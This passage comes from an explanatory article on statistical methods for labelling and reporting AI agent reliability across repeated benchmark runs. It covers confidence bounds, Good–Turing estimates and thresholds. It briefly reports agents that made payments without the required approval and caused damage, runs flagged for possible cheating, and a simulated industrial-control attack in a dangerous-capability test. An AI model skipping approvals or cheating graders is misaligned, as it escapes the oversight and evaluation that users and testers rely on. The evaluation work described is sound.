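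Testers can also estimate how many tasks are reliable without labelling each one. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) calculates the probability that each task's p exceeds a threshold and uses these probabilities to estimate how many tasks exceed it. With the coding agent's prior, each of the ten tasks it always solved has about an 84% chance of having p above 0.9. About eight of the ten should therefore be that reliable, but testers can't tell which eight from the results.

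Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, tested a more flexible prior that combines up to four beta distributions. They used 104 sets of results with 80 runs per question, fitted the prior to five of those runs, and predicted success measures for 60 runs. On 3,600 science questions, the average error was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for the plug-in estimator. On one set of 30 mathematics problems, the errors were 4.8 and 12.9 points.

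Shrinkage loses its advantage when there are enough runs. Tironi and colleagues found that the unbiased estimators of pass@k and pass^k were more accurate when k was no larger than n, the number of runs per task, and they recommend using them in that case. Their data came from questions rather than agent tasks. Shrinkage can also improve estimates on average while making some worse, because it pulls an unusual task's estimate towards the others even when that task's record is accurate.

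### How many new tasks would another round solve?

Good–Turing estimation predicts how many unsolved tasks an agent would solve if the tester ran the whole benchmark once more. After n rounds, with one run of every task in each, the estimate is:

new tasks solved in the next round ≈ tasks solved exactly once / n

In the example with p = 0.05 on 200 tasks, the agent solves about 41 tasks exactly once in five rounds, so the estimate is about eight new tasks. The true expected number is 7.7.

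Leaving out one of the n rounds shows why the formula works. The solved list loses the tasks that the agent solved only in that round. Averaged over all n rounds, the number lost is the number of tasks solved exactly once, divided by n. This is how many tasks a typical round adds to the other n − 1. The next round would add slightly fewer, because it follows n rounds instead of n − 1.

Alan Turing developed the method while working on the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953, according to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025). It originally applied to samples in which each observation belongs to one species. In *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019) analysed a version for observations that can have several features, just as several tasks can be solved in one round. They proved that,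 without assumptions about how p is spread, no other estimator's worst-case error shrinks at a faster rate as rounds are added.

The number of tasks solved in exactly one of the five baseline rounds, divided by five, estimates how many hard tasks a sixth round would have solved without planning. This would have been an easy check on the planning results.

Further runs may solve new tasks even when the estimate is zero. If the agent solved no task exactly once in five rounds, the interval that Chang and colleagues give for small counts would include averages of up to 0.7 new tasks in the next round.

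Predictions for many more rounds are less certain. Li, Xin and colleagues note in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) that the basic estimator has very high variance. To estimate how many theorems a language model knows, they use a smoothed version that also counts items seen twice, three times and so on. Smoothing steadies the estimates, but it can't remove the limits on predicting pass@k far beyond the number of runs made.

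### More tasks or more runs per task?

For the small coding agent, the variance of p between tasks is about 0.104 and the average of p(1 − p) is about 0.053. The table uses these values in Milletarì and Kundu's variance formula to give the standard error of the agent's average success rate, in percentage points. The third column assumes the tasks are a random sample from a larger population, and the last column covers only the tasks that were run.

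| Tasks | Runs per task | Error for the population | Error for these tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 128 | 8 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Running each of the 128 tasks eight times takes as many runs as running 1,024 tasks once each, but it more than doubles the error in the estimated average for the population of tasks. Even unlimited runs of the 128 tasks would leave an error of 2.8 points. A tester who only wants the average on a fixed benchmark can ignore the variance between tasks, so extra runs work as well as extra tasks.

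Treating repeated runs as separate tasks makes the average look more precise than it is. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs of each of 20 tasks. The standard error was 7.3 points when calculated correctly and 2.5 points when all 400 runs were counted as separate tasks. They also warn that more runs can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

A tester can also run every task once and repeat only some of them. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that one run per task gives the exact average if each task has the same outcome on every run, but the tester can't know that without repeating some tasks. Its method repeats a random subset and counts how often the two outcomes differ. If they rarely do, the confidence interval for the average can be narrower.

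They tested this on five recorded outputs for each of 880 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Limited to 1,100 outputs, the method used one for every problem and a second for 220 of them. For 15 of 16 model configurations, its intervals were narrower than those from 1,100 outputs picked at random, and the median reduction in width was 30.6%. These intervals cover the average over the recorded outputs, not performance on new problems.

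The method did much worse on agents. In tests where each run consisted of up to two agent attempts, its intervals were narrower than those from random picks in only 6 of 144 comparisons. Cheng and colleagues prove their best results for tasks that have the same outcome on every run, but agents' outcomes often vary between runs.

These ways of improving the average do little to make the label of a single task more reliable. In the LiveCodeBench test, 660 of the 880 problems had only one output. After one success, the lower bound on p is 0.05, and after one failure, the upper bound is 0.95, no matter how many other tasks the benchmark contains.

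## How should tasks be labelled and reported?

Testers usually run each task a few times and then sort the tasks into named groups. The names often imply more than the counts support. *AOI*, which ran its agent five times on each of 86 tasks, calls the 29 that the agent never solved "hard capability boundaries" and concludes that they need a better architecture rather than more runs.

### Labels in use

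Five failures in a row are compatible with any p up to 0.45, so they don't show that the agent can't solve a task. In *AOI*, 36 tasks were still unsolved after three rounds, and the agent solved seven of them in the last two rounds.

*AOI* also reports that GPT-4o-mini and retrained versions of the agent failed the same 29 tasks, and it names knowledge that the agent lacked, such as how to restore access to a database. This evidence could support a claim about ability. However, the paper's appendix describes a task about a misconfigured network port that the original agent failed in all five rounds and a retrained version solved in four of five. This is hard to reconcile with the report that the retrained versions solved none of the 29.

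*Bank-World* reports its results more carefully, giving the number of its 25 tasks in each setting that a model solved in none, one to seven, or all eight of its runs. For GPT-6.1 Sol on the tasks without a simulated user, the numbers were 5, 12 and 8. The paper calls these "observed counts" and adds that pass^k predicts fresh runs only if the runs are independent and the configuration stays fixed. On one task, all 32 runs by the four models failed. The paper traces one of these failures to a specific mistake rather than calling the task impossible. The agent read how much of a loan the customer had already drawn, then left that amount out of its calculation.

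The middle group, with one to seven successes in eight runs, is still too wide. It includes tasks with one success, where p is at most 0.47, and tasks with seven, where p is at least 0.53. *CoworkerBench* has the same problem with "solved inconsistently", which covers both one and two successes in three runs. Printing the number of successes next to the label solves this.

Grouping tasks by their counts can still explain a change in the average. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports the pass rate alongside the share of tasks solved in every run (the floor) and in at least one run (the ceiling). In its example, a model first solves nine of ten tasks in all four runs, then its pass rate falls from 90% to 60%. If it now solves six tasks every time and the rest never, the floor and ceiling both fall to 60%. If it solves nine tasks at least once but none every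 time, the ceiling stays at 90% and the floor drops to zero. The paper describes the first change as a loss of capability and the second as a loss of reliability. However, four failures on a task are consistent with a p of up to 0.53, so the model may still be able to solve some of the tasks it seems to have lost.

### Why "every run succeeded" is a poor test

A label that requires every run to succeed ranks five successes in five runs above 19 in 20, even though 19 in 20 is much better evidence of reliability. The lower bound on p is 0.78 for 19 in 20 and 0.55 for five in five. An agent with p = 0.6 succeeds in every run in 8% of five-run tests, but it succeeds in at least 19 runs in only about 0.05% of 20-run tests.

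Such a label also rewards developers for testing less. An agent with p = 0.95 has a 77% chance of earning it after five runs and 36% after 20.

### Labels that state the evidence

A better scheme compares the confidence bounds on p with a reliability threshold r, which the tester fixes in advance along with the number of runs. It has four labels:

- "Unsolved in n runs" means that no run succeeded. The tester adds the upper bound on p.
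- "Sometimes solved" means that the runs included both successes and failures and that the upper bound is below r. The tester adds the count, c of n.
- "Reliably solved at r" means that the lower bound is at least r.
- "Undecided at r" covers every other result. The tester adds the count and both bounds.

Bhardwaj's *AgentAssay* uses a similar rule with three verdicts. An agent passes if its whole confidence interval is at or above the threshold, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise labelled "inconclusive". Splitting the "fail" verdict in two distinguishes an agent that has never solved the task from one that solves it half the time.

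The table applies the four labels at r = 0.8, using exact bounds with a 5% error on each side.

| Successes | Lower bound | Upper bound | Label at r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0 | 0.45 | Unsolved in 5 runs |
| 1 of 5 | 0.01 | 0.66 | Sometimes solved |
| 3 of 5 | 0.19 | 0.92 | Undecided |
| 5 of 5 | 0.55 | 1 | Undecided |
| 14 of 14 | 0.81 | 1 | Reliably solved |
| 19 of 20 | 0.78 | 0.997 | Undecided |
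| 20 of 20 | 0.86 | 1 | Reliably solved |

Each verdict depends on how likely an agent with p = 0.8 is to get the same result. Such an agent succeeds in five of five runs 33% of the time, but in 14 of 14 only 4.4% of the time and in 20 of 20 only 1.2%. Fourteen or 20 straight successes therefore show that p is at least 0.8, but five don't. Nineteen successes in 20 runs aren't quite enough either, because an agent with p = 0.8 does at least that well in 6.9% of tests.

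Three successes in five runs don't show that p is below 0.8, because an agent with p = 0.8 gets three or fewer 26% of the time. It gets one or none less than 1% of the time, so a task solved once in five runs can be labelled "sometimes solved". Two successes don't quite rule out p = 0.8, because the upper bound is 0.81. The two-stage testing scheme described earlier stops at two successes in five, so its error is 5.8% instead of 5%.

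"Sometimes solved" means the agent can solve the task, but not reliably enough. "Undecided" means the tester has too few runs to tell, and more runs will usually resolve this unless p is very close to r.

A task with p at least r can only be mislabelled "sometimes solved", and one with p below r can only be mislabelled "reliably solved". Only one of the two bounds can therefore cause an error for any given task, so the chance of mislabelling it is at most 5%, provided the runs are independent and the grader is correct.

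The method for calculating the bounds can also change the label. Wilson's method, which doesn't guarantee its error rate for every p, gives a lower bound of 0.804 for 19 successes in 20 runs, so the task would count as reliably solved.

### Thresholds for measuring progress

Some thresholds exist to compare models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which a fitted curve predicts success half the time. Task length is measured as the time a human expert needs to complete the task. METR also publishes an 80% horizon.

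An average success rate across tasks doesn't show how reliably a model solves each one. GPT-5 had a success rate of roughly 50% on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. Across its runs, it always solved about a third of them, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. METR runs each task six times, and even six successes give a lower confidence bound of only 0.61 on the task's success rate.

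METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and broken tasks would distort the result. One of the measure's authors, writing for METR (2026), estimates that it would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% broken. If 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero. The same author warns that a 50% horizon of several hours doesn't mean people can hand over every shorter task, because some are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time.

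### Thresholds for using an agent

For someone deciding whether to use an agent, the threshold depends on what failures cost. If a success saves an amount B and an uncaught failure costs an amount L, the agent pays off on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × L. The break-even threshold is therefore:

r = L / (B + L)

The threshold r is 0.8 when the loss from a failure is four times the gain from a success, and 0.98 when the loss is 49 times the gain.

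The threshold can be lower if someone checks the work and can try again. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that must be consistent. An agent needs a success rate p of at least 0.63 (1 − 0.05^(1/3)) to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Seven successes in a row are enough to show that it meets this threshold.

However, this calculation assumes the check catches every failure. If it accepts one in ten bad results, an agent with p = 0.63 delivers good work 91% of the time and bad work that the user believes is good about 5% of the time.

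An unsupervised agent has to succeed every time. To have a 95% chance of completing ten jobs in a row, it needs a p of about 0.995 (0.95^(1/10)). Showing this for one task would take 598 runs without a failure.

A pass rate also does not distinguish harmless failures from harmful ones. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a leading model passed one task in 27 of 32 runs but caused damage in five. The 95% interval for the damage rate was 5% to 33%. At the observed rate, a tester who ran the task three times would have a 60% chance of seeing no damage.

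An agent that succeeds more often isn't necessarily safer. *Bank-World* checked nine tasks in which agents had to get approval before making a payment. Claude Opus 5.5 broke this rule in 11 of the 61 runs in which it made payments, while Grok 4.7 followed it in all 67 of its runs. Yet on the tasks with a simulated user, Opus succeeded in 44% of its runs and Grok in 36.5%. Testers of unsupervised agents should therefore count harmful failures separately and set a limit on them, because the success rate alone would favour Opus.

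Regression tests check whether a change has made an agent worse. Anthropic expects a pass rate of nearly 100% on them and suggests adding a task once an agent solves it at a high rate. Under Bhardwaj's rule for comparing versions, the new version fails if the drop in pass rate is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. It passes only if the drop is not significant and the test had enough runs to detect a meaningful one. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

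The condition on the number of runs matters when tests are small. If the old version succeeded in 20 of 20 runs and the new one in 17 of 20, a drop at least that large would appear by chance about 12% of the time. The change may still have made the agent worse, since 20 runs of each version are too few to rule out a drop of ten percentage points.

### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

In a test for a dangerous ability, one genuine success shows that the ability exists. *EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026), a proposed standard for recording agent tests, therefore keeps two separate records. The first shows whether a behaviour happened at least once, and later runs without the behaviour don't change it. The second shows whether the behaviour recurred when the tester reran the scenario. The second record's label "confirmed" needs the number of repeats beside it, because a single repeat is enough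 for that label.

A record without a success is harder to interpret, because an attacker can make many attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies limits on the chance that an agent completes a multi-step task within a given number of attempts. For independent attempts at one task, the upper bound on p after n failures gives such a limit directly:

chance of at least one success in K attempts ≤ 1 − 0.05^(K/n)

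After ten failures in ten runs, the upper confidence limit on an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is still 95%, so the test has ruled out very little. Lowering that limit to 10% would take 285 failures in a row.

The label "unsolved in n runs" should also name the model version and the limits on each run. When Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial control systems, AISI was right not to treat this as proof that the model lacked the ability. AISI reports that a newer version later completed the simulation in three of ten attempts. The earlier version might never have managed it, but its failures came under a limit of 100 million tokens per run, and AISI's results were still improving at that limit.

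### The objection from cost

Strict thresholds can take too much money or time for long tasks. According to Bhardwaj, a complex agent run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so 100 runs of each of 50 tasks would cost $25,000 to $75,000 every time a developer changes the agent. METR runs each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs, which usually takes one to two weeks including repairs and checks. Labelling a task "reliably solved at 0.8" requires at least 14 runs, which would more than double that total.

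A tester who can't do more runs can label the task "undecided", which only replaces a stronger label that the runs didn't support. The table shows how many successes lead to each label at r = 0.8.

| Runs | Sometimes solved | Undecided | Reliably solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2–5 | Not possible |
| 10 | 1–5 | 6–10 | Not possible |
| 20 | 1–12 | 13–19 | 20 |
| 50 | 1–34 | 35–44 | 45–50 |

At this threshold, none of *AOI*'s 86 tasks would count as reliably solved. The 29 without a success would be labelled "unsolved in five runs", and at least 30 of the others would be undecided. These labels are less satisfying than the published ones, but five runs per task can't support stronger claims. If a threshold of 0.5 is high enough to be useful, a tester limited to five runs can use that instead, because five successes would meet it.

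People still have to make decisions about undecided tasks, and the safer assumption depends on the decision. An employer considering whether to let an agent do an undecided task unsupervised should assume that the agent is unreliable at it. Someone assessing a dangerous ability should assume that the agent may have it.

### What to report

A report on repeated runs should give readers enough information to check the labels and apply their own thresholds:

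1. **The number of runs and successes for every task.** Li and colleagues publish how many tasks each model solved in none and in all of its 20 runs, but a reader with a different threshold needs the count for each task. If several models attempted the same tasks, each needs its own counts.
2. **The agent configuration.** This includes the exact model version, the harness, the settings and the limits on time, tokens and memory. According to Anthropic, even the number of runs in progress at once and the network bandwidth can affect scores.
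3. **The dates of the runs.** A provider can change a model without changing its name, and AISI tested two versions that were both called Mythos Preview.
4. **The grader and any corrected grades.** METR flags runs in which an agent may have cheated, and several people review them before settling the score. A report should say how many grades changed.
5. **The treatment of faults.** *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests AI models that simulate an environment, counts crashed tests as errors and evenly split verdicts as inconclusive, and reports both separately from passes and failures. Bousetouane likewise doesn't blame the agent for a grader's errors or count an unknown result as a pass.
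6. **The stopping rule.** Readers need to know the planned number of runs and whether early results could end the test or extend it.
7. **The threshold, the confidence level and the method for the bounds.**

A task's entry can be short: "19 of 20 runs succeeded; undecided at 0.8; exact one-sided 95% lower bound 0.78; number of runs fixed in advance; one run repeated after a server fault."

The tester should choose the threshold r, the stopping rule and the treatment of faults before the runs. Choosing r afterwards doesn't affect the bounds, but it lets the tester call almost any task reliable by setting r just below the lower bound.

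Reporting how the unsuccessful runs failed also helps. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, 93% of the small coding agent's unsuccessful runs ended with a solution that the tests rejected, and only 0.4% ran out of time, so more time would probably not have helped much. A developer could not have learned this from the label "unsolved in eight runs".
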